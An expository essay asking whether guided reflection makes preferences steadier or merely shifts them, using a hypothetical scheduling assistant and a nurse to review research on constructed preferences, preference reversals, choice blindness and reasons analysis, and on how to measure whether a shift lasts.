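# Does guided reflection make personal preferences more stable, or only change them?

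## What reflection can do to a preference

Guided reflection is any procedure in which someone else's questions, tasks or materials lead a person to think about what they want before they answer. A doctor does this with a patient who must plan for treatment they may later be too ill to discuss. A survey team does it by giving people balanced reading and a group to argue with, and an AI system can do it in conversation before it records what a user cares about. The hope in each case is that a considered answer will guide later decisions better than a quick one.

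Suppose a software assistant is about to store a number for how much weight a nurse gives to income against free time, from 0 (only free time matters) to 100 (only income matters). For a year, it will use that number to accept or decline extra shifts on her behalf and to choose which job advertisements she sees. She first says 60. The assistant then asks her some questions, and after thinking for twenty minutes she gives a second number. That number could be a clearer view of what she wanted all along, a new preference, or just an effect of the mood the questions put her in.

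### Preferences, attitudes and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "someone prefers X to Y". People express preferences by ranking or rating particular options, such as tea and coffee, or the early shift and the late one. Attitudes need not be comparative. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes them as likes and dislikes toward anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism. A nurse may dislike both early and late shifts, and we would need to know her preference to tell which she would take if she had to work one of them.

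Values are more general. They are aims that a person considers important across situations, such as security, achievement or care for others. A nurse who values security, for example, may consider it when she chooses a mortgage, a candidate to vote for and a ward to work on. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind one of the most influential theories of values, lists ten broad ones and holds that each person ranks them by importance. Here, "value priorities" means that ranking at a given moment. Schwartz also holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value but conflict with another. A reflection step can raise such a conflict. A question that sets overtime pay against a daughter's birthday can bring up considerations that a quick rating on a slider from 0 to 100 would not.

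Knowing someone's values is not enough to predict their preferences, though. Hanel and colleagues recount a study in which people in Brazil, India and the UK described situations where a given value mattered. For equality, some thought of treating all one's children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, others of abolishing racism, and it was rare for more than half the participants in a country to name the same example. Two nurses could both rank security first and still answer 80 and 30, because one pictures savings and the other being home at night. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must build specific preferences out of more basic values. People look for cues as they do this, and those cues may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative.

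### Finding an answer or making one

One view is that when the assistant asks the nurse what she prefers, she already has a preference and recalls it, well or badly. Much of economics takes this view, assuming that people have a complete ranking of the options and reveal it through their choices. The rival view is that she forms the preference while answering. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

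Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, uses an old joke about three baseball umpires to distinguish three views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, just as people might read their preferences like a thermometer, perhaps with some error. The second calls them as they are, just as people might know their preferences the way they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them, just as people might form a preference only when they have to state one. Slovic takes the third view, at least for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery.

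Slovic's main evidence is the preference reversal, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite orderings. In a study in a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets. One gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, the other 2 chances in 12 of winning 79, and both carried some risk of a loss. People chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot above it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect go away by working through thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

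This probably happens because people think about amounts of money when asked about price, but look for a good reason when asked to choose. Slovic describes a later experiment in which people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put the higher cash value on the computer; 41% of them reversed in this way. Similarly, if the assistant asks the nurse to put a cash value on each of two contracts, pay will probably influence her answer more than if it asks her to pick one.

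Defenders of the retrieval picture can reply with Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis", which Sugden (2024) describes in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. It holds that people have coherent underlying preferences, and that although unfamiliar tasks bring out biases, people with enough incentive and experience make considered choices that reflect those preferences. If that is right, reflection is a kind of practice at reading one's own mind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott assumed a hidden rationality wherever none was visible, and left psychology only the errors to explain. He drew a comparison with eyesight, where people overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance. That error is also evidence of how ordinary judgments of distance work.

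Tests have produced mixed results. Sugden and his co-workers found that violations of the standard theory of choice often persisted after people had done the task repeatedly for pay. Slovic mentions two teams that eliminated preference reversals, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Twenty minutes with an assistant provides very little of these conditions. It is also unclear whether the penalties revealed an existing preference or instilled a new one.

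Part of the disagreement comes from the word "constructed". *Values and preferences* (2011) separates two meanings: that a preference changes with context, and that a person calculates it at the time of choice. A preference can be calculated each time and still stay the same, just as few people remember what 17 times 24 is, but anyone who works it out correctly gets 408 every time. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) likewise argues that stable preferences are compatible with theories of construction. So evidence that the nurse worked out her answer on the spot is not by itself evidence that she would work out a different one next month.

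There is also a case that psychologists took construction too far. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that some of the best-known demonstrations used rather unusual tasks, and that people have more stable "inherent" preferences which matter most when they actually experience a thing. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, offer the case of a child who has never eaten chocolate. The child has no preference for chocolate over broccoli, but may well have a disposition toward sweet food that will produce one at the first taste. They want to keep both pictures, and point to a formula from Amos Tversky and Simonson that does so:

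V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

Here V is how good option x looks to someone in context S, v is the worth that x has for them in any context, g is what this particular context adds or takes away, and θ sets how much the context counts. For the nurse, S includes the assistant's questions. If reflection changes v, the change should last after the conversation ends, but it should disappear if reflection works only through g. Her second answer is a single number, V, so she cannot tell from it how much came from each term. Kivetz and colleagues criticize most behavioral studies of preference for never checking whether their effects persist.

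She may also have had no complete preference to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences by how they can close. Some close in only one way, given more knowledge or reflection, and "retrieval" describes these fairly. Others could close in several ways, so the order of the assistant's questions might decide whether the nurse settles on 45 or 70. A third kind never closes, because the person cannot compare the two goods. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman called people "dumbfounded" when they see their own conflicting answers side by side and have no sense of which is truer. If the nurse is in that position, she will still type a number if the form requires one, even though it doesn't reflect a settled preference.

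### How preferences settle with experience

Most researchers hold some middle view, which Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) express well in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. People construct their preferences when they are new to a subject and settle into more stable ones as they gain experience. Their example is a man shopping for his first baby stroller. He notices that some strollers are heavier than others, but cannot tell whether a heavy one is better because it is stable or worse because it is clumsy, or how much weight should matter. A mother who has pushed a heavy stroller is certain that she wants a light one, so she looks only at those.

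Their experiments suggest that the kind of experience matters. In one, 84 students chose between annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the points they earned. Some students started with hard choices, where getting more of one thing meant giving up some of another. Others started with easy choices, where one noise was plainly worse. The easy-choice group reported stronger preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that this group was also less consistent, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the groups did not differ significantly in the total number of times their choices contradicted their final ratings. In another experiment, 39 students made twelve choices among microwave ovens, and the share of choices that contradicted their later ratings fell only from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Nobody retested these students a week later.

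The easy-choice group's confidence is a problem for anyone designing a reflection step. Easy questions could make the nurse feel surer of her preferences without making her more consistent. Her working life hasn't given her practice with these choices either. She may have worked night shifts for fifteen years without ever having to put a number on how she trades income against free time.

### Four possible results

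Whether reflection changes a preference and whether it makes the preference more stable are separate questions. A preference is stable if a person's answer varies little when someone asks the same question again with no new prompting. A preference can change and then remain stable. Hoeffler and Ariely allow for this by distinguishing between a preference becoming stable and a person acquiring a taste. For example, many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones, and the new preference may be more stable than the old one ever was.

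Reflection can therefore leave a person with the same answer held more steadily, a new answer that lasts, a new answer that fades, or a noisier answer. With invented numbers, the nurse's replies might look like this:

| Result | Before reflection, on three days | Right after | Months later, on three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, held more steadily | 60, 52, 67 | 60 | 59, 61, 60 |
| New answer that lasts | 60, 58, 62 | 40 | 41, 39, 40 |
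| New answer that fades | 60, 58, 62 | 40 | 61, 58, 61 |
| Noisier answer | 60, 58, 62 | 45 | 72, 41, 64 |

The assistant has only one reply from before the reflection and one from right after, and these replies are identical in the two middle rows. To tell the four results apart, it would need to ask again later and know how much people's preferences change over the same period without any reflection.

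If the nurse gives the same answer after reflection and holds it more steadily, the assistant can store 60 and little goes wrong at first. The danger is that everyone may mistake a steady answer for a correct one. Suppose her 60 is based on a mistake about what overtime pays after tax. If she never examined that mistake, reflection has only made her surer of a number she would drop if she saw a payslip. An assistant that assumes her steady answer is correct has no reason to raise the matter again that year.

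If a new answer lasts, an assistant that kept the old one will go on booking extra shifts at 60 for a nurse who now wants her evenings. Storing the 40 fixes that, but the reason for the change also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences can change because beliefs, values or tastes change, and she may simply have learned something about her pay or her health. The questions may also have influenced her. Asking people for reasons can change what they choose, and a question about missed birthdays is hardly neutral. In their 1988 chapter *Knowing What You Want*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein warn that when people do not know what they want, the method of asking can introduce systematic error by hinting at the "correct" response. Such an error may not wear off. If it doesn't, the nurse will spend her year according to a preference that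 came from whoever wrote the questions, and will sincerely report it as her own.

Now suppose the 40 fades. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) saw this in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, where students imagined choosing between two jobs. Their ratings of features such as salary and vacation shifted in favor of the job they picked, then returned close to where they started within a week. The study was small and no real job was at stake, and the researchers expect such changes to last longer when the situation is new to the person or when they keep going back over the decision. But if the nurse follows the same course, the assistant will be wrong for 51 weeks out of 52, turning down shifts she would have taken on the basis of what she said after reflection.

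When the nurse's answers are noisier, there may be no right number to store. Her replies still average about 60, but the assistant recorded only one of them, and it would have scheduled her year differently if it had asked on another evening. *Knowing What You Want* lists confusion as one way that questioning adds random error. The chapter also describes a subtler fault, in which the method makes a person's opinions seem clearer than they are and so draws out judgments that are too extreme. An assistant that presses the nurse to commit herself might record an 85. It could not distinguish that number from the 85 of a colleague who had meant it for twenty years, so it would fill both their weekends with shifts.

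## How to tell a steadier preference from a moved one

An experiment needs at least two groups and three measurements to distinguish a lasting change from a fading one. A researcher randomly assigns nurses to spend twenty minutes either reflecting or doing something unrelated. All the nurses rate income against free time before the session (time 0), just after it (time 1) and some weeks later (time 2), with no further prompting between the last two ratings.

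### Shifts and what remains of them

Call the average ratings of the nurses who reflect R0, R1 and R2, and those of the comparison group C0, C1 and C2. The shift is the change in the reflection group minus the change in the comparison group over the same time:

S1 = (R1 − R0) − (C1 − C0)

S2 = (R2 − R0) − (C2 − C0)

retained share = S2 / S1

S1 is the shift just after reflection, S2 is the shift weeks later, and the retained share is the part of the first shift that is still present at time 2. Here are some invented averages:

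| Group | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, if the shift fades | 50 | 60 | 52 |
| Reflection, if the shift lasts | 50 | 60 | 59 |
| Comparison | 50 | 51 | 50 |

If the shift fades, S1 is (60 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 9 points and S2 is (52 − 50) − (50 − 50) = 2 points, so the group retains 2/9 of its first shift, or 22%. If it lasts, S1 is again 9, but S2 is (59 − 50) − (50 − 50) = 9, so the group retains all of it. The group's average fell by a point after time 1, but so did the comparison group's, so there is no reason to attribute that drop to reflection wearing off.

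Subtracting the comparison group's change removes whatever change would have happened anyway. If the hospital announces a pay freeze in the second week, both groups may start to care more about income. Both groups also answer the same question three times, which may itself change their answers. Random assignment matters because nurses who volunteer to reflect may already be rethinking their hours.

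The retained share is unreliable when the first shift is small. If S1 were 1 point and S2 were 2, the formula would give 200%, which could easily be noise. The 22% above is also imprecise. Suppose each group has 200 nurses and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each shift then has a standard error of 2 points, so a later shift of 2 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −2 to 6. The group may have kept none of the first shift or about two thirds of it. Reports of a retained share should therefore include both shifts and their margins of error.

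The result also depends on when time 2 falls. *When Flexibility Is Stable* recounts an experiment by Walster in which people rated jobs at various delays after choosing between them. After 4 minutes they liked the chosen job less than before, apparently out of regret. After 15 minutes they liked it more, and after 90 minutes the ratings showed no change. Time 2 should come weeks later, because other changes can take much longer to fade, such as opinion shifts after a deliberative poll (a survey of a random sample before and after it discusses balanced materials).

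### What an average can hide

A group's average can stay still while everyone in the group moves. Take four nurses who reflected:

| Nurse | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 60 |

If the comparison group stays at 50, these nurses have a retained share of 100%, yet an assistant that stored their answers at time 1 would be wrong about all four. Individual changes can also cancel out earlier. If the questions push half the nurses up to 70 and the other half down to 30, S1 is zero even though reflection changed everyone's answer.

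A measure of steadiness can detect the first problem. It is the average size of each group's individual changes from time 1 to time 2, ignoring direction. The four nurses' answers moved by 40, 20, 20 and 40 points, an average of 30. If answers in the comparison group moved by 8 on average, reflection made answers less steady. If the reflection group's answers had moved by 3 instead, reflection would have made them steadier, and that could be true even if it never changed the group's average answer.

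However, this measure also counts fading. When a group's average falls from 60 to 52, its members must have moved by at least 8 points on average, even if their answers contain no noise. To separate fading from noise, a researcher can ask the same question twice in each session, spaced apart, and see how much the two answers differ.

### How much answers vary without reflection

Two studies that repeated questions show roughly how much noise to expect. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, paid people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People judged 60 pairs per session, with sessions about two days apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that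 people would not recognize them.

The 404 people who completed three to five sessions gave an answer other than their most common one 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. For someone who tossed a coin each time, that rate would be only about 38% over ten answers, because whichever patient came up more often would count as the usual answer. A rate of 20% is therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and guessing.

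People changed their answers more often in harder cases. They were steadiest on pairs where seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less steady where the features split evenly. Keswani and colleagues also used each person's answers to the other pairs to estimate how close a given choice was for that person, and found that answers were less stable when the choice was closer. People who weighed more features also changed their answers more often.

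An earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), suggested the same. It ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analyzed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. People departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time on contested pairs and 1% of the time or less on easy ones. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on every repeated pair.

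Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people chose differently when they saw the same pair again. In the larger experiment, people could change each choice before confirming it, and on the repeated pairs they did so less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

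Unstable answers also limit any system that learns from them. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict people's choices. They measured instability by how often a person changed their answer to a repeated question and by how much models fitted to that person's separate sessions disagreed. They then compared people who were unstable on both measures with people who were stable on both. When each person had their own model, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable people. When a single language model was trained on everyone's answers, it was 5 points higher. For the unstable people, personal models also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

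Some of the apparent drift comes from fitting the models, though. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted one type of model to different sessions of the same person, the models' predictions matched in about 80% of cases. When they simulated people who applied one fixed rule without error, the predictions still matched in only 89%. So about half of the disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind.

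Suppose 100 nurses choose between two closely matched contracts, reflect and choose again, and 15 of them switch. Those switches wouldn't show that reflection changed their preferences, because people changed their answers to hard kidney cases about that often without any reflection. Nurses might be steadier about their own hours, since the kidney studies covered only days or weeks and the people in them had no personal stake. A study of nurses would therefore need its own comparison group, which would choose twice without reflecting. An assistant helping a single nurse would have no comparison group, so it would have to estimate the random variation from her own repeated answers.

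It can also be hard to tell which changes are noise. Some people in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features as the sessions went by. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

### Choices that leave a mark

Even a retained share of 100% would not show that reflection had uncovered what the nurses wanted all along, because fairly arbitrary events can have long-lasting effects on preferences.

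Making a choice may change a person's preferences for years. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) had students rate how happy they would be to vacation in each of 80 places. The students then made hypothetical choices between pairs of places, most of which they had rated equally. They rated all the places again a few minutes later, and once more after two and a half to three years. Places they had picked from equally rated pairs rose in their ratings and were still higher years later. For another group of students, a computer picked at random, and its picks had no such effect.

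In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen object that when an experiment has people rate options, choose between them and rate them again, the rating of the chosen option can rise even if the preference hasn't changed. Suppose a student rates Greece and Thailand 4 out of 6 each, but likes Greece a little more. She will probably pick Greece. When she rates both places again, she may well give Greece a 5, because ratings are noisy and the second may reflect her slight preference where the first didn't.

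Sharot and colleagues checked for this by letting the computer's group choose freely after all the ratings. The places these students later picked had already risen in the ratings made just after the computer's choices, so part of the effect is what Chen and Risen describe. But the rise was larger among students who had made their own choices before rating again. I put less weight on the three-year result because only 18 of the 39 students returned, nine in each group.

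The students also never took the trips, whereas a nurse would work the shifts she picked. Sharot and colleagues mention evidence that experiencing a chosen option weakens the effect, so it may be weaker for her.

Other tests of the idea have produced conflicting results. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments designed to avoid the artifact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect when real money was at stake. In their online experiment, people first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse, so the researchers could decide at random who would pick the target and who would reject it. When people later chose between the target and a third lottery, with neither obviously better, they took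 the target about equally often whether they had picked or rejected it before.

Both results could be right, because the first choice in the lottery experiment was easy, and Sharot and colleagues found lasting gains only after hard choices. A reflection step that makes a nurse weigh her evenings against her savings is closer to a hard choice.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Researchers can also make people believe they gave an answer they did not give. Psychologists call the failure to notice the change choice blindness. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes the original experiment, in which people saw two photographs of faces, picked the more attractive one and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Most people did not notice. Some gave reasons that could only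 apply to the face they had rejected, such as liking the earrings when the face they had picked wore none. In a later version, people chose again from the same pairs, and they picked the face they had first picked 93% of the time after an ordinary trial but only 56% of the time after a swap.

With faces, the effect of explaining a swapped choice may not last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) measured how much more attractive people found the face they had picked than the one they had rejected. Later in the same session, the gap was 0.68 standard deviations for pairs where people had only made a choice, and 0.38 where they had explained a swapped one. About two weeks later, the gaps were 0.54 and 0.55. Explaining a real choice raised the gap to 0.91 in the first session, but it also fell, to 0.58, by the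 second.

Political opinions kept more of the change. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people at a Swedish university how far they agreed with 12 political statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person on a tablet, which had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half the people only read out their positions, while the others also explained them. People could correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and after about a week.

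The tablet altered answers to randomly chosen statements, so the untouched answers serve as a comparison group. Relative to them, the altered answers had moved 12.8 points toward the false position after a few minutes and 4.6 points after a week, so 36% of the shift remained. In a repeat with 232 people, the shifts were 12.1 and 7.3 points, so 60% remained. These averages include the answers that people corrected. Among the altered answers that people did not correct, 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original a week later, compared with 12% and 17% of untouched answers.

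Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. Among altered answers that people accepted, the immediate shift was about 10 points larger when they had also explained the answer. This finding is less certain than the main one because people who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones, so those they accepted may have been the ones they cared about least. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment.

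A lasting shift in preference may partly be a false memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted altered answers later misremembered 68% of them in the direction of the alteration. Someone who believes she told a researcher that she supports a policy has some reason to think she does. Strandberg and colleagues therefore see the shift as a reasonable response to odd evidence about oneself.

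There is also some doubt about how often people fail to notice the swaps. Taya and colleagues found that people objected to only 17% of swaps at the time, but by the end of the session 24 of the 32 participants had reported the swaps in some form. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered survey answers before a Swedish election, and people noticed no more than 22% of the changes. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried the method in Argentina, but voting intentions did not move as they had in Sweden. People were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they raised no objection.

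The problem extends to the judgments that developers collect to train AI systems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses, then sometimes presented the other response as their pick when asking for their reasons. They failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps. The study did not measure whether they came to prefer the swapped response. Still, if an assistant misstates the nurse's answer when reading it back, she may well accept the mistake and give reasons for it, and this could have some lasting effect on her preference.

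A researcher can test for this kind of influence by adding a second reflection group and randomly assigning nurses to the two groups. One group gets questions that begin with missed birthdays, and the other gets questions that begin with the mortgage. If the nurses are discovering what they already wanted, both groups should have about the same average at time 2, though a bias shared by both sets of questions could also produce that result. If one group averages 40 and the other 65, the questions caused the difference, even if each nurse keeps giving the same number.

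## Asking people why they like something

The simplest way to make someone reflect is to ask for reasons. Before the nurse rates two job contracts, the assistant could have her write down what she likes and dislikes about each. Psychologists call this reasons analysis. It gives her no new information and no argument to respond to. But in experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues, people who wrote down their reasons ended up with different preferences from people who didn't, and were later less happy with their choices.

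### Jams and college courses

The best-known of these experiments, in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), compared 49 college students' opinions of five strawberry jams with the ratings of trained experts. The experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, so the quality varied widely. After tasting them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, having been told this was just to organize their thoughts. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their major. The experimenter threw these sheets in the trash. A second experimenter, who did not know which group a student was in, then collected anonymous ratings of the jams from 1 to 9. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel go through the procedure in a teaching video.

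The researchers measured how closely each student's ratings followed the experts', on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* (The MIT Press Reader), the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report 0.55 for students who had not analyzed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

Newell and Shanks suggest less dramatic explanations. Students may have wanted their ratings to match the reasons they had just given, in case anyone checked. The discarded sheets and anonymous ratings make this less likely, although people may want to be consistent even when nobody is looking. Most of the students also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have been explaining flavors they had partly forgotten. In an early version of the experiment, five students who wrote their reasons straight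 after tasting each jam agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to prove much. Still, an assistant would usually ask the nurse about shifts she has to remember or imagine, so she could have the same difficulty.

The bigger problem is judging people's preferences by how well they match those of experts. Someone who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, and there are no experts on how much this nurse should enjoy her evenings.

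The second experiment in *Thinking too much* used a more serious decision and a better standard. In it, 243 students received detailed information about nine psychology courses. The "experts" were students who had already taken those courses. One group only read the information. Another wrote down why they would or would not want to take each course. A third stopped at every piece of information to rate whether it made them more or less likely to take the course.

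Wilson and Schooler report that both kinds of reflection made choices agree less with expert opinion. The results for writing reasons were weaker than this suggests. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Thinking Too Much*, students who rated every piece of information preferred the better courses less strongly than the control group did, but students who wrote reasons did not differ significantly from the control group. Both groups were about as likely as the control group to register for the poorly rated courses and less likely to register for the highly rated ones, though writing reasons had the smaller effect.

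Wilson and Schooler think writing reasons can do harm by drawing attention to poor criteria, while rating every feature does harm by making the options look more alike. If an assistant asked the nurse to score each contract on twenty features, from parking to pension, she might end up nearly indifferent between two contracts even though she had started with a clear favorite.

### Choosing a poster to take home

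Agreement with experts doesn't show whether people were worse off by their own standards. So Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let people live with their choices for a few weeks.

Researchers showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which other students had rated highly. The other three were humorous and much less popular, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21 answered questions about their major and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters. The experimenter said the study was over and, as a surprise, let each woman take home a copy of the poster she liked best. The copies were rolled up and the experimenter left the room, so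 nobody saw which one a woman took.

At the end of the semester, on average 25 days later, another experimenter phoned the women and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. The last row of this table combines the five answers into a score where 0 is average:

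| | Wrote reasons | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters, 1 to 9 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Average rating of humorous posters, 1 to 9 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Took home an art poster | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Satisfaction weeks later | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Women who wrote reasons rated the two kinds of poster almost equally, while the other women strongly preferred the art. Those who wrote reasons were also less satisfied weeks later. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study included so few people. The gap between 95% and 64%, for example, is consistent with a true difference of anywhere from roughly 10 to 50 percentage points.

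Wilson and colleagues checked two simpler explanations for the later dissatisfaction. Writing reasons did not seem to have put the women off posters in general, since just before choosing, they rated the poster they went on to pick as highly as the control group rated theirs. It also did not seem to have left them indifferent among the five, since their ratings were about as spread out as the control group's. The later dissatisfaction is more surprising because people tend to like a thing more once they have chosen it, as in the vacation study by Sharot and colleagues.

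Wilson and colleagues think the women's original taste came back once the posters were on their walls, but they say this explanation needs more direct tests. The experiment supports it only indirectly because the women never rated all five posters again, so nobody can calculate how much of the change lasted.

If the women were unhappy because writing reasons had led them to the wrong poster, those who wrote reasons and still took an art poster should have been as happy as women in the control group who took one. But their average satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 in the control group. The difference may mean nothing, because the groups had 14 and 19 women and the women's own choices determined which poster group they were in. But writing reasons may also have reduced satisfaction in some way unrelated to which poster a woman chose.

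### How a written reason becomes a rating

Wilson and colleagues explain the results with the example of someone looking at a Monet. She likes it but cannot say exactly why. When someone asks her for reasons, she thinks of whatever is plausible and easy to put into words, such as that some of the colors are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. These reasons suggest that she doesn't like the painting much, so she adopts that opinion, at least for a while. If she has to choose during that time, she acts on her new opinion. Later she stops thinking about her reasons and goes back to her usual way of looking at paintings.

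The idea that people are poor judges of their own reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses, so they explain a response by looking for something that would plausibly have caused it.

The women's written reasons fit this account. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For the art posters, the averages were 1.59 and 1.20. It may be easier to explain what is funny about a cat than what is beautiful about water lilies. Nearly everyone in the control group preferred the art, so these lists were probably a poor guide to what usually makes such posters appealing.

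When a research assistant scored how much liking each woman's reasons expressed, the scores correlated closely with her ratings (0.93 on average) and also predicted which poster she took (0.58). An opinion she already held could have shaped both her reasons and her ratings, so the correlation doesn't prove that the reasons caused the ratings. The large difference in ratings between the two groups is better evidence, because the women were randomly assigned to write reasons or not.

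Wilson, Sara Hodges and Suzanne LaFleur described this process in a 1995 paper as inferring one's attitude from accessible thoughts, meaning those that come to mind easily. Which thoughts come easily can depend on chance. If the nurse has just paid a large bill, "it pays more" will come to mind first.

We can write the same account as arithmetic. Suppose a person's rating is a weighted sum of an option's features:

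rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is how good the option is on one feature, and each w is how much that feature counts for her. Reasons analysis changes the w's but not the x's. Say that contract A scores 8 for pay and 3 for how at ease the nurse feels with the team, while contract B scores 5 and 8. If she normally gives pay a weight of 0.3 and the team 0.7, A gets 4.5 and B gets 7.1. But pay is easier to write about than a feeling of ease. If writing down her reasons swaps the two weights, A gets 6.5 and B gets 5.9, and she signs for A. A month later her weights have returned to normal, and she rates the job 4.5.

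An assistant could easily miss this. In the poster experiment, ratings predicted the women's immediate choices about equally well in both groups. In earlier studies that Wilson and colleagues describe, the attitudes people stated after analyzing their reasons predicted their later behavior poorly. If the assistant checked straight away whether the nurse picked the contract she had just rated higher, it would probably find that she had, but her rating could still be wrong for most of the year.

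Some psychologists reject the starting point of this account. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reexamine one of Nisbett and Wilson's best-known studies, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks point out that people usually looked at the pairs from left to right. Someone who preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the one before would end up choosing the final pair, and would be right to say they had judged quality. Newell and Shanks also cite later research in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

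A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's paper adds that the stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer one, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. The commentator compares this to testing color vision in dim light. People might report their reasons accurately when they have some.

These objections weaken Nisbett and Wilson's general claim more than they weaken the poster result. The posters differed, so the women could have had good reasons for their preferences. Wilson's account requires only that some of those reasons are harder to write down than others, and that people forget the ones they left out when they give a rating.

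### Who changes and who doesn't

People who know a subject well seem to change less. Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken. Among women who had taken few, those who wrote reasons gave the art posters an average rating of 5.56 and the humorous posters 6.08, while those who didn't write reasons gave them 7.39 and 3.63. Among women who had taken more, the averages were 6.50 and 4.97 for those who wrote reasons, and 6.25 and 4.17 for those who didn't. The later drop in satisfaction was also concentrated among the women who knew less about art.

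This evidence is weak by itself. Only 35 women answered the question about art courses, and the tests of whether knowledge made a difference were not significant for either the ratings or later satisfaction. A more focused test, which compared the less knowledgeable women who wrote reasons with everyone else, was significant for satisfaction. A 1989 study of political attitudes by Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn had also found the same pattern. Their explanation is that knowledgeable people's beliefs mostly support the same opinion, so whichever few come to mind will support the opinion they already have. People who know less have more mixed beliefs, so the few that come to mind can easily support a different opinion.

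The assistant's questions about night shifts, which the nurse has worked for fifteen years, may therefore pose less risk to her than questions about a kind of contract she has never had.

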